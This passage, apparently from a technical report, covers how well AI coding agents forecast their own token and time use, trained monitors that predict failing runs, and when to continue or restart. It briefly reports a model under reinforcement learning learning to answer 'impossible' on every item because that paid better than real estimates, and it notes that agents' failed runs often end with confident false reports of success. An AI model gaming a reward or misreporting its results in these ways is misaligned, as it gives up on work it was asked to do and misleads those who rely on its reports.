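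The program's advantage came mostly from using data collected during the run. For GPT-5.4 on software faults, the program's average error before the start was 144,000 tokens, against 152,000 for the agent's own forecast. During the run, the program's average error fell to 80,000 tokens and the agent's to 126,000. The most useful data were the amount of text in the last model call, the number of items left in the agent's plan, and the number of calls without progress. Updating the forecast after every call took about 33 milliseconds of computing per run.

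The program needs history from similar tasks. On an unfamiliar kind of task, its errors during the run were 47% larger than the agent's own, but after it had learned from 20 tasks of that kind, they were 15% smaller. It also forecasts only what a run will cost, not whether the run will succeed, which other researchers have trained failure monitors to predict.

### Stopping when the agent says "impossible"

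Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible". The table shows the share of tokens on failed runs that this rule would have saved.

| Model | All four settings | Warehouse | Software faults | Failed software runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 91% | 20% | 12 of 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 71% | 51% | 12 of 20 |
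| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 74% | 45% | 8 of 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 85% | 7% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 42% | 29% | 7 of 18 |

The rule also stopped some runs that would have succeeded, lowering overall success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Lin and colleagues report false-abort rates of 2.2% to 6.6%, but these understate the risk to successful runs because their denominator includes estimates from failed runs.

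In the warehouse runs, GPT-5.2 wrongly answered "impossible" in 176 of 1,279 estimates, or 13.8%. But half of the runs were designed to fail, so this error was only possible in the roughly 640 estimates from successful runs, and the model made it in more than a quarter of them. Each run supplied ten estimates, so a rule that stops a run when the model answers "impossible" would have stopped at least 18 of the 64 successful runs.

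No model made a false abort on software faults, which is more encouraging for the shop. But the researchers tested only 512 of up to 3,715 points per model, and an agent that has to answer after every turn has more chances to give up wrongly. With about 45 successful runs for the best models, the test could also have missed a false-abort rate of a few percent. The developer might reasonably treat "impossible" as a reason to check the run before stopping it.

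### Training an agent to estimate

Some of the weakness seems easy to train away. Lin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to judge whether positions in a simplified version of Sokoban were still winnable within the budget. Half of them were. The model judged 25.5% of the positions correctly, which is worse than chance. After *supervised fine-tuning* on examples with correct answers, it judged about 90% correctly. The researchers conclude that the model already had most of the ability and needed to learn how to express it.

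Estimating the remaining cost was harder. The untrained model's ranges contained the true cost in 10.5% of winnable positions. Fine-tuning followed by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones, raised this to 47%, and the middle of the range was then typically 28% away from the true cost. Training the model to give very wide ranges raised the share above 90%, but the middle of the range was then off by about 170%, too inaccurate to be of much use for planning.

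Without the supervised examples, reinforcement learning failed completely. The model learned to answer "impossible" every time, and in another attempt it gave single numbers where the task required ranges. The reward explains the first failure. For a position with true remaining cost r, a range from L to H earned

1.8 × (1 − (H − L)/r)

if it contained r and was narrower than r, and nothing otherwise. Correctly answering "impossible" earned 0.2. Half of the test positions were unwinnable, so a model that always answered "impossible" would average 0.1. The untrained model averaged 0.021. Giving up every time paid almost five times as well, and the model rarely produced a range good enough to learn that it could earn more. After fine-tuning on examples it averaged up to 0.277, so it no longer had a reason to give up on everything.

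The skill didn't carry over well to other tasks. Models trained in one setting kept only 17% to 36% of their reward in another. After the same training on real software faults, the small model judged feasibility correctly only 29% of the time and gave no usable ranges to score. Larger models may learn more, but these results don't show that an agent trained on puzzles can estimate how long the developer's payment fault will take to fix.

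### Why some forecasts are too high and others too low

The agents in AgentTime usually overestimated how much time they would need, while the models Lin and colleagues studied underestimated it. Both results can be right because the studies asked different agents about different things.

One difference is that AgentTime asked for forecasts in minutes. Models' training data includes a great deal about how many minutes or hours tasks take people, who are usually slower than agents, but probably much less about how many tokens an agent uses. Bai and colleagues also asked for token forecasts before the start and found that every model's forecasts tended to be too low, with a correlation of at most 0.39 between forecast and actual use.

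Forecast accuracy also depends on whether a run gets stuck, because a forecast that would be generous for a run that goes well can be far too short for one that gets stuck. Garikaparthi gave GPT-4o six jobs that involved using tools. Its forecasts were 11 and 15 times too long for two jobs that took about ten seconds. The other four runs lasted just over ten minutes, and the forecasts for three of them were too short. All four ended within seven seconds of each other, so a time limit probably stopped them.

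Long runs are also overrepresented among forecasts made during runs, because they offer more points at which to ask. Suppose half of an agent's runs take 5 turns and half take 20, and it always forecasts a total of 10. Its forecast is too low for half of the runs. But if someone asks after every turn except the last, 19 of every 23 answers come from the long runs, so 83% of the answers are too low. An agent can avoid this by raising its forecast as the run goes on. The larger number of forecasts from long runs can't fully explain Lin and colleagues' result, because their models' first estimates, one per run, were also mostly too low.

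The main tests in AgentTime and BAGEN also had no models in common, and no study here tested the same agent's forecasts in both minutes and tokens, so we can't yet tell how much of the disagreement comes from the unit. The developer's record of past forecasts should therefore note which agent made each one, in what unit and at what point in the run.

### How much an overrun should count

Her agent forecast 30 minutes and has now run for 60. To judge how unusual that is, she can compare it with the agent's past forecasts. For each past run, let

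x = ln(running time / forecast)

so x is positive when the run took longer than forecast. If m is the average of x and s its standard deviation, a run that has reached time t on a forecast of f is

z = (ln(t/f) − m) / s

standard deviations beyond what is usual for this forecaster. If x follows a bell curve, the share of runs that get this far is 1 − Φ(z).

AgentTime gives enough information to estimate m and s. On average, the forecasts were 1.3 times the running time for Fable, 1.4 times for Astra and 3 times for Sol. Combining these ratios with the typical misses gives an s of about 1.2 for Fable and Sol and 1.3 for Astra. (The sigma of 1.4 used earlier for Fable treated its typical miss as a median, but it is a geometric mean, which implies a somewhat smaller spread.) So Sol's forecasts are about as consistent as Fable's. If the developer divided each of Sol's forecasts by three, they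 would typically miss by a factor of about 2.6, the same as Fable's.

The table applies this to a run that was forecast to take 30 minutes and is still going at minute 60. The first row shows a hypothetical agent whose forecasts are typically off by a factor of three and are as likely to be too high as too low. The middle columns add runs that can't succeed and never stop by themselves, making up 5% or 20% of the total.

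| Forecaster | Other runs that reach minute 60 | Chance of being doomed, if 5% were at the start | Chance of being doomed, if 20% were at the start | Median wait if the run isn't doomed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical miss of 3, no bias | 31% | 15% | 45% | 62 min |
| Fable 5.1 | 21% | 20% | 55% | 41 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21% | 20% | 54% | 47 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 44% | 79% | 30 min |

For the unbiased forecaster, nearly a third of ordinary runs take more than twice as long as forecast, so the overrun is weak evidence of trouble. If one run in twenty would never stop by itself, a run that has reached twice its forecast still has an 85% chance of stopping. The same overrun is much more serious for Sol, which typically needs 10 minutes when it forecasts 30. At minute 60 it has taken six times as long as usual, and the developer should have started to suspect a problem well before minute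 30.

The table also shows that Sol's overrun gives her more reason to fear that the run will fail, but if it succeeds, she can expect a shorter wait than with the other agents.

These numbers are rough. AgentTime timed each run until the agent stopped, whether or not its work was correct, so a run not counted as doomed in this table may still end with a wrong fix. The tasks also ranged from exam questions to days of research, and forecasts for similar faults in one shop may be more consistent, which would make the same overrun more informative. Twenty or thirty of her own past forecasts would probably be a better guide, as long as she allows for runs that a time limit cut off.

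Forecasts that are usually too low have the opposite effect. If an agent's median run uses twice as many tokens as it predicts, a run that reaches twice its forecast is typical, and half of all runs will use more.

If the developer had instead told Astra to work for 30 minutes, she could expect it to stop close to that, because it typically misses requested times by a factor of only 1.2. If it were still working after an hour, she would have good reason to check whether a command had hung.

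## Can a run that will fail be recognised early?

An agent's recent steps might show whether its run is likely to fail, which elapsed time alone can't do. At minute 60, one agent may be one test away from a working fix while another is rewriting the same function for the fifth time. Agents tend to be late in concluding that a task is impossible, so several research groups have built outside *monitors*, programs that read a run in progress and score how likely it is to fail.

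Researchers usually grade a monitor by its *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful run, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Anyone using a monitor to stop runs also has to choose a cutoff score.

### Learning from how old runs ended

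*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor on finished runs from about 4,900 software tasks. Nobody had marked where those runs went wrong, so the paper based its labels on the final test results. It cut each run into short windows and labelled every window of a failed run "abort". It labelled windows of successful runs "continue", or "deliver" if they came from the last two steps. Some of these labels are misleading, because a run can fail after many sensible steps. But with 61,000 windows, behaviour common in failing runs should still stand out.

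The monitor is a small open language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its input is the step number and the agent's last three actions with their results, and it outputs a probability for each of the three labels. The probability of "abort" is the failure score. Liang and colleagues trained five copies and averaged their scores, which cost about $0.00024 per check.

The monitor scores a run at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and stops it the first time the score reaches the threshold. A successful run therefore survives only if its highest score stays below the threshold. To set the threshold for GPT agents, the researchers took the highest score from each of 90 successful runs and chose a value that would have stopped at most 5% of them, or four runs.

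They also tested a rule that used only the step count and scored a run higher the more steps it had taken. To compare runs with similar spending, they sorted the checks into four groups by how much the run had spent so far and calculated the AUC within each group. Step count had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. The trained monitor, which used the last three steps, had an AUC between 0.56 and 0.62, so those steps helped modestly in predicting failure.

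Length is still of some use, because failed runs were longer than successful ones for both agents on both benchmarks. The comparison removes most of that difference by first sorting the checks by spending.

Liang and colleagues replayed recorded runs and stopped them at the threshold. The table shows the results for two agents, GPT-5.6 Luna (a much cheaper relative of Sol) and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

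| Benchmark | Agent | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Change in cost per working fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Luna | 5.0% | 1.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Luna | 43.5% | 27.8% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Sonnet 4.6 | 19.8% | 8.4% | −30.6% |

In the first row, the monitor stopped only 6 of 119 failing runs, along with 3 of 306 successful ones. In the third row, it stopped 40 of 144 successful runs, more than five times the intended share, although its AUC was almost the same in both rows. Liang and colleagues suggest that successful runs on Pro are longer, so they go through more checks and have more chances to cross the threshold. A developer who adopts such a monitor should set the threshold using her own successful runs.

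### When does monitoring pay for itself?

Liang and colleagues give a simple condition. Let g be the share of running costs that the monitor avoids by stopping runs, m the cost of monitoring as a share of running costs, and r the share of successful runs that it stops. Monitoring multiplies the cost per working fix by

(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

This is below 1, so that fixes get cheaper, when g > m + r.

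Suppose the shop runs its agent on 100 faults at $10 each and 60 runs succeed, so each working fix costs $16.67. A monitor that costs $20 in total stops 12 of the 40 failing runs and 3 of the 60 that would have succeeded, each when 60% of its cost is still unspent. This saves 15 × $6 = $90, so g is 9%, m is 2% and r is 5%. Since g is greater than m + r, the monitor lowers the cost per working fix, in this case to $930/57, or $16.32.

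But the developer has saved $70 and lost three fixes, which comes to about $23 per lost fix. If a working fix is worth more than that to her, she is better off without the monitor, unless she can get the lost fixes back cheaply. With v for the value of a fix and c for its cost without monitoring, the condition becomes

g > m + r × v/c

The simpler version assumes that a fix is worth only what it costs to produce, which is little when agents are cheap to run. On SWE-bench Verified with Luna, the monitor saved about $1.55 over 425 runs but lost three working fixes, so it was worthwhile only if each fix was worth less than about 50 cents.

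The condition also explains how a more accurate monitor can lose money. Liang and colleagues asked large general-purpose models to judge the same windows. Claude Opus 5, judging Sonnet's runs on Verified, had the highest AUC in the study, 0.747. Stopping runs early saved 16% of their cost, but the checks cost 45% as much as the runs, and Opus stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded, so the cost per fix rose by 35%. On Pro, where Sonnet's runs were more expensive, the same judge lowered the cost per fix by 26.5%.

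### Reading the model's activations

A monitor can also use *activations*, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a *probe*, a simple statistical formula that turns activations into a probability of failure. The agents were three small open models playing a crafting game or buying items on a simulated shopping site.

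Ruan and colleagues put a gate after each of the first six rounds and stopped any run whose failure score was too high. A run that would have succeeded has to get through every gate. If two gates each pass 98% of these runs, the share that gets through both could be from 96% to 98%, depending on whether the gates stop the same runs. So they tried all 46,656 combinations of six strictness levels across the six gates and chose the one that saved the most tokens while keeping enough of the successful runs.

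When set to keep 90% of successful runs, the six gates together saved 25% to 60% of tokens, depending on the model and the task, while the best single gate saved 3% to 40%. When set to keep 95%, the six gates saved 14% to 45%. A scorer that used only simple signs of behaviour, such as error messages and the amount of text, did worse. In one shopping test, it saved 10% of tokens, while scoring based on activations saved 42%.

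Ruan and colleagues also calculated how much data it takes to guarantee such a target. Even if a frozen set of gates stops none of n successful test runs, the highest share of successes that can be guaranteed to get through, at 95% confidence, is 0.05^(1/n). With the 51 working fixes in the shop's log, that share is at most 94%. Guaranteeing 99% takes 299 successful runs.

The developer can't use a probe on a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, because she can't see its activations, although OpenAI could.

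### Stopping a run but keeping its edits

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines a monitor that can stop a run with a way to pass on any useful work the run has done. The monitor is less than a tenth the size of each StopLoss model. It reads the description of the fault and the eight most recent steps, and it can't stop a run during the first 20 of the 100 steps allowed.

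The monitor was trained on more than whether each run finally passed or failed. Each run's commands were replayed to count how many of the originally failing tests passed at each point, and these counts were used in training. The monitor was also trained to rank a successful run above a failed run on the same fault.

With a threshold meant to stop 5% of successful runs, the monitor caught 23% to 35% of failing runs across four agents and saved 15% to 20% of all tokens. A rule based only on step count, with the same 5% target, saved 10% to 12%, so step count alone has some value here. For one agent, Qwen3.5-9B, the step-count rule caught as many failing runs as the monitor, but later, so it saved 11% of tokens instead of 16%.

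After an alarm, a new run starts with an empty history and the original code. The agent can inspect, apply or remove the old run's edits, which are available as an *overlay*, and is warned that they may be wrong. Wang and colleagues didn't pass on a written summary because they found that it led the new run to follow the old run's mistaken reasoning.

The largest gain came with Qwen3.6-27B and a looser threshold, meant to stop 25% of successful runs. The monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs, 80 of which would have succeeded. Restarting with the overlay turned 33 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures, which raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting from scratch turned 23 failures into successes and 22 successes into failures, for a success rate of 66.8%. Compared with running each task once, restarting with the overlay used 44% more tokens and restarting from scratch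 used 18% more.

### A hard task or a bad run?

A monitor can get a good AUC by giving every attempt at a task that task's failure rate, without using any information from the run itself. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two faults in Django, a toolkit for building websites. An agent tried to fix each fault ten times, and succeeded nine times on one and once on the other. Such a monitor would score every attempt at the first fault 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9.

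Pairing each of the 10 failed runs with each of the 10 successful ones gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failure is on the hard fault and the success is on the easy one, and the monitor ranks them correctly. In 18, both runs are on the same fault and tie. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, so these add 9. In the last pair, the failure is on the easy fault and the success is on the hard one, and the monitor ranks them wrongly. The AUC is therefore 0.90, but among runs on the same fault it is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

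In general,

pooled AUC = w × (same-task AUC) + (1 − w) × (different-task AUC)

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. In the Django example w is 18%. In the large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it was below 0.07%, so the pooled AUC contained almost no information about whether a monitor could tell a good run from a bad one on the same task.

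The table gives their results for about 80,000 software runs by three older Llama models.

| Basis of the prediction | Pooled AUC | Same-task AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Task's failure rate, ignoring the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Predictions of failure are still somewhat accurate when comparing runs of the same task, and more so later in the run. But for Qwen3-Coder, a stronger model, the same-task AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first 20 turns, which is no better than chance.

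Probes trained on activations did no better. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained them on two open models that had each tried 500 software tasks ten times. The same-task AUC averaged 0.51, although the activations almost perfectly predicted which software project the agent was working on. The savings that Ruan and colleagues found still hold, because stopping hopeless tasks early saves tokens even if the probe detects only that the task is hard. But in that case, the developer might have learned as much without starting the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that reached an AUC of 0.84 on SWE-bench Verified using only the properties of the task.

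*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. Bulut rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts from a model's first few tokens whether its answer will be right. After four tokens, the probe's AUC was 0.85 across problems but 0.50, no better than chance, between attempts at the same problem.

The StopLoss results can't show whether it has the same weakness, because each agent tried each task only once. For Fail-Fast, some evidence comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues removed the recent steps from the monitor's input and left the description of the fault. The alarm rule still took account of how far the run had got. At the 5% threshold, the monitor caught 39.0% of failing runs by Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 39.8% before. For Qwen3.6-27B the share fell from 30.5% to 22.8%, so the recent steps mattered more there, but the monitor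 still relied mostly on the description.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, adapted the Fail-Fast monitor and trained it only on pairs of runs from the same task, so that it couldn't rely on differences in task difficulty. After 20,000 tokens, it distinguished failing from successful runs of the same task no better than chance (AUC 0.50 on 32,406 runs). Prediction was harder here than in Wang and colleagues' evaluation, because the monitor lacked their test-by-test progress data and had to judge runs early. By that point, the agent had run a test in 88% of runs but had edited code in only 33%, so there was often no fix to judge.

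### Whether a fresh run would do better

Suppose half of the agent's runs at the shop succeed, and a monitor sounds an alarm on 30% of failing runs and 5% of successful ones. After an alarm, the developer's run has a 14% chance of success. If every fault is equally hard and the alarm was triggered by something going wrong in this run, a fresh run has a 50% chance, and she should probably restart. If the alarm was triggered by a hard fault, a fresh run also has a 14% chance, and she would have to repeat the first half hour. The monitor's pooled AUC is the same in both cases.

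*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) describes three reasons a run may fail. If the task is too hard, the user should stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, the user should switch to a stronger one. Trying again with the same model is worthwhile only if this particular attempt went wrong.

On runs by seven models, monitors similar to Fail-Fast had a pooled AUC of about 0.62, compared with 0.92 for a score based only on how often other models failed each task. Adding a monitor's score to existing information about the task and the model made no measurable difference.

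The restarts from scratch in Wang and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation. Of the 194 runs that the monitor stopped, 80 would have succeeded if left alone, and 81 succeeded when the same tasks were restarted from scratch. The stopped runs were less likely to succeed than runs overall (41% compared with 67%), but restarting barely changed their success rate. The gain from the overlay therefore seems to come from the saved edits rather than from the monitor's ability to spot runs that had gone wrong.

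A fresh run does worse still when it shares a budget with the old one. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed runs from four combinations of model and harness with a limit of 75,000 tokens per task. Stopping the lower-scoring half of runs at 20,000 tokens and restarting them solved 5 to 8 percentage points fewer tasks than letting every run continue. Continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 combinations of budget, threshold and agent.

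In two of the four combinations, restarting the runs that the monitor picked beat restarting the same number at random, by up to 2 points. Srinivasan and colleagues found that nearly all of this gain came from which tasks the monitor chose to restart. Choosing the worse runs within a task added at most a quarter of a point. But they tested only restarts from scratch at one early point, so restarting might still help an agent that has spent an hour repeating the same edit.

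The same model can succeed at a task in one run and fail in another. When Shi and Assunção analysed repeated runs by two older Llama models, these differences between runs accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes. In the newer agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, the share was roughly 20% to 30%. Restarting could therefore turn some failures into successes if a monitor could identify the failing runs.

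Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how good such a monitor would need to be. They imagined a team that has 250 tasks and a fixed supply of tokens, and already uses the tokens on the more promising tasks first. Stopping runs early helped only if the monitor's same-task AUC reached 0.84 with 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. Early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55, far below both thresholds. The thresholds depend on having other tasks to use the tokens on, so they don't apply directly to a developer with one fault.

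### When runs of the same task do look different

Failures may be easier to recognise near the end of a run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) measured agents' confidence throughout runs in which they researched a question over many steps. In runs that ended with a correct answer, confidence at the final step was 15 percentage points above its average over the first 70% of the run. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, it was 6 points below that average. Confidence before the final step predicted failure poorly.

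Some studies overstate how well monitors detect failure early because they test them a quarter of the way through each run. That point depends on the run's final length, so testing there gives the monitor information about the length that it wouldn't have during a live run. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one published monitor and tested it after a fixed number of turns instead, its AUC fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

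Weaker agents' failures are also easier to recognise. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a same-task AUC of 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. If that trend continues, monitors will have the most difficulty recognising failures by the newest agents, whose failed runs often end with a confident report of success.

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) provide the best evidence that runs of the same task can differ recognisably. They had three models attempt each task 50 times, across customer service, software tool use and medical diagnosis, and kept only tasks on which the model both succeeded and failed. They then represented the meaning of each action and result as a list of numbers, and compared new runs with runs whose outcome they knew. The same-task AUC reached 0.95 on complete runs.

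Predicting the outcome partway through was harder. Gill and colleagues' program stopped a run only when its confidence in success or failure was at least 90%. In customer service, it stopped 45% of runs early and predicted the outcome correctly for 84% of those, which saved 20% of the steps. In tool use, it stopped 37% early and was correct for 90% of those. In medical diagnosis, its early predictions were about as accurate as guesses.

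Their method needs finished runs of the same task, including at least one success and one failure. A company training a model has plenty, because it typically runs each task 8 or 16 times. The shop's developer is unlikely to have any, because she has no reason to start another run once one has fixed the double charge.

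## When should an agent continue, re-plan, restart, ask for help or give up?

By minute 60, the developer has paid for an hour of running time that she can't get back. Economists call this a *sunk cost*. It is the same for every option, so it shouldn't count for or against continuing.

What happened during the hour still matters, because the agent may have reproduced the double charge or ruled out half the code, and a fresh run would have to repeat that work. The hour is also evidence about whether the run is doomed. In the example where 20% of runs are doomed, the chance that hers is one of them has risen to 51%. She can separate this evidence from the sunk cost by imagining that a colleague paid for the hour and has just handed her the run, with its files and history. She should do whatever she would do in that case.

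### Comparing the next minute with its cost

Let V be the value of a working fix compared with what she would have if she stopped the run. Let c be the cost of one more minute, including the agent's tokens and any cost of waiting. Let h(t) be the chance per minute that a run still live at minute t produces a working fix. The next minute brings an expected gain of h(t)V and costs c, so she should continue while

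h(t) × V > c

V is easiest to measure in minutes of running cost. If the agent costs 20 cents a minute and a fix is worth $20 to her, V is 100 minutes, and she should continue while the chance of success is above 1% per minute.

This rule is optimal if the hazard falls from now on. Suppose she plans to stop at some later minute s. Her expected net gain between now and then is

∫ [h(u)V − c] × S(u)/S(t) du, integrating from u = t to s

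where S(u)/S(t) is the chance that the run is still going at minute u. If the hazard only falls, the part in square brackets stays negative once it becomes negative, so every later stopping time loses. Until then, each further minute gains.

In the 20% example, the hazard among runs still going peaks at about 2.1% per minute near minute 15, then falls. The table shows when she should stop for each of three shares of doomed runs. As before, the other runs have a median of 30 minutes and a sigma of 1.

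| Share of runs doomed at the start | Stop at, if a fix is worth 100 minutes | Stop at, if a fix is worth 500 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | minute 247 | about 38 hours |
| 5% | minute 114 | minute 269 |
| 20% | minute 63 | minute 162 |

If 20% of runs are doomed and a fix is worth 500 minutes, she should keep going until the chance that her run is doomed reaches 84%. Until then, the remaining chance of success is worth more than the minute she would save by stopping.

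A growing remaining time therefore isn't a reason to stop by itself. In the row with no doomed runs, the expected remaining time rises throughout the overrun and passes 100 minutes, the full value of the less valuable fix, at about minute 150. She should still continue until minute 247, because she can stop later if the run hasn't finished. When some runs are doomed, the expected remaining time is infinite from the first minute, yet the run is worth starting. If she stops at minute 63, she gets a fix 62% of the time for an average of 40 minutes of running, a net gain of about 22 minutes.

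### When the rule stops a run too soon

An agent mostly reads in the first few minutes, and hardly any runs finish then. In the 20% example, the hazard stays below 1% per minute until almost minute 4. A developer who values the fix at 100 minutes and applies the rule from the start would stop every run immediately.

The same thing happens before a known milestone. Suppose the agent has written a fix and started tests that take 20 minutes. The run can't finish before the tests do, so the hazard is zero until then. But if the fix has a 40% chance of passing, waiting takes 20 minutes and brings an expected 40 minutes' worth of value, so the agent should wait.

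In both cases she needs to look beyond the next minute. She should continue if there is any later time s for which

V × (chance of success by s) > c × (expected running time until s)

*Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) gives the same condition for programs that control robots or play games and can refine each decision several times before acting. Stopping at the first refinement whose gain is too small to justify it is optimal if later gains are never larger. Otherwise, a later gain can justify continuing through an unhelpful step.

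The longer view also works with a log of past runs. In the shop's log, each additional working fix from a second hour takes 240 minutes of running, so continuing at minute 60 is worthwhile only if a working fix is worth more than 240 minutes. But a run is as likely to produce a wrong fix in that hour as a working one. If a wrong fix takes her 100 minutes to find and undo, a working one must be worth more than 340 minutes.

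*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies a related rule to language models solving maths problems. After every token, a small program uses the model's activations to estimate the chance that the final answer will be right, and stops the model if that chance falls below the value of a fallback, such as passing the problem to a person. Davidov and colleagues prove that this does at least as well on average as always letting the model finish, if the estimates are exact. Real estimates aren't exact, but the method still worked well on two small models. When it let Phi-3 answer only a tenth of a set of olympiad problems, 64% of the answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point.

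This rule can also stop a run too soon, because it doesn't account for information that might arrive during a wait. Suppose the fallback is worth 30% of a correct answer and a run has a 25% chance of success, so the rule stops it. However, a test is about to finish, and it has a one in four chance of going well. A good result would raise the run's chance of success to 80%, and a bad one would lower it to about 7%. Waiting for the test, and using the fallback only if it goes badly, has an expected value of 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 30%, or 42.5% of the value of a correct answer, compared with 30% for stopping immediately. Davidov and colleagues call this the option value of waiting.

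### When a fresh run is better

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out the basic theory of restarts in 1993. They studied *Las Vegas algorithms*, programs that always give a correct answer but take a random time to find it. If each run is an independent draw and she restarts every run that reaches minute τ, the expected total time until a success is

E[min(T, τ)] / P(T ≤ τ)

where T is the length of an uninterrupted run. This is the cost per success again, measured in running time. The best cutoff makes it as small as possible, and *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) explains that finding this cutoff requires knowing the distribution of run lengths.

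In the 20% example, the best cutoff is about minute 34, and the expected total time is about 60 minutes. Any cutoff between 20 and 60 minutes adds at most about 4 minutes to that total, so she doesn't need to be precise. The basic rule gives the same cutoff. When fresh runs are available, a success in the current run saves her only the 60 minutes she would otherwise spend on them, so V is 60. The hazard falls below 1 in 60 at minute 34.

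With other distributions, restarts help much less or do harm. If no runs are doomed, the best cutoff for the same lognormal only reduces the average from 49 minutes to 44. If run lengths follow the bell curve with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, restarting at minute 30 raises the average from 30 minutes to 52. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017) shows that the usefulness of restarts doesn't depend on the scale of the distribution, so it doesn't matter whether the shop's faults typically take 30 minutes or three hours.

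The classic case for restarting comes from search programs. In the late 1990s, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues ran randomised search programs many times on the same puzzle. Most runs were short, but a few were so long that the average run time never stabilised, a sign of a very heavy tail. An unlucky early choice could leave a program searching a huge region that contained no solution, and frequent restarts got rid of these long runs. An agent makes a similar mistake when it spends an hour searching the payment code for a fault that is in a button.

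Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also found a restart schedule for someone who doesn't know the distribution. *A Generic Bet-and-run Strategy for Speeding Up Traveling Salesperson* (2016) gives the first seven run lengths as 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 4, in any unit of time. The schedule continues by repeating the whole sequence so far, then adding a run twice as long as the longest, and so on. Its average total time is at most a logarithmic factor longer than that of the best cutoff. But *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023) points out that the schedule may be slower than never restarting. In tests of a logic-solving program, *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) found that a cutoff tuned to each problem was on average 2.7 times as fast as this schedule, but only 1.06 times as fast as never restarting.

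A limited budget makes the schedule riskier. With a unit of 10 minutes, the first seven runs take two hours, and the longest of them lasts 40 minutes. An agent that always needs 45 minutes to fix a fault would fail within those two hours on this schedule, though it would succeed in one uninterrupted run. Jain and Vedam (2026) prove in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* that every fixed cutoff shorter than the budget has this weakness for some distribution of run lengths.

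A restart cutoff chosen for one model can work badly for another. On seven faults in SymPy, a mathematics library, agents could make up to 30 calls to the model. Restarting GPT-5.6 Luna after 16 calls raised its success rate by 2.3 percentage points, but a later analysis traced the gain to a single failed run. The same cutoff lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate by 42 percentage points, because many of its successes came after call 16. Luna's gain disappeared on a larger set of 19 faults.

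### Is the run at fault, or the task?

Suppose the developer can spend one more hour on the fault. She should restart if a fresh run is more likely than the current one to succeed in that hour. In the 20% example, the current run has a 33% chance. If bad luck alone dooms a run, a fresh one has a 60% chance, so she should restart.

If runs fail because the agent cannot fix some faults, there is a 51% chance that this fault is one of them, and a fresh run has only a 37% chance of success. Even that small advantage depends on the first run having been slow because of bad luck. If the fault itself takes a long time to fix, a fresh run will be slow too, and it will have to repeat all the reading.

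Each failed attempt makes it more likely that the agent can't fix the fault. If 20% of faults are beyond the agent, a second attempt of up to an hour is worthwhile only if a fix is worth more than the cost of running the agent for about 125 minutes. That threshold rises to about 380 minutes for a third attempt and about 1,400 for a fourth.

Even with an accurate failure monitor, whether an agent should restart after an alarm depends on how often fresh runs succeed. Jain and Vedam consider a monitor that is right 90% of the time, for an agent that fails half its runs. If fresh runs never succeed, restarting after every alarm lowers the success rate by 5 points, because false alarms end runs that would have succeeded. If fresh runs succeed 80% of the time, restarting raises the success rate by 35 points.

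A restart must also begin with a fresh context, because an agent that tries again within the same run still reads its failed attempts. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this as contamination that raises the error rate of later attempts. The old edits may still be useful, though. Across the three models that Wang and colleagues tested, restarts that offered the agent its old edits raised success rates by 3 to 5 points but used more tokens than restarts from scratch, which raised them by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Saving the edits as soon as the alarm went off, before the agent had finished making them, led to more failures among runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

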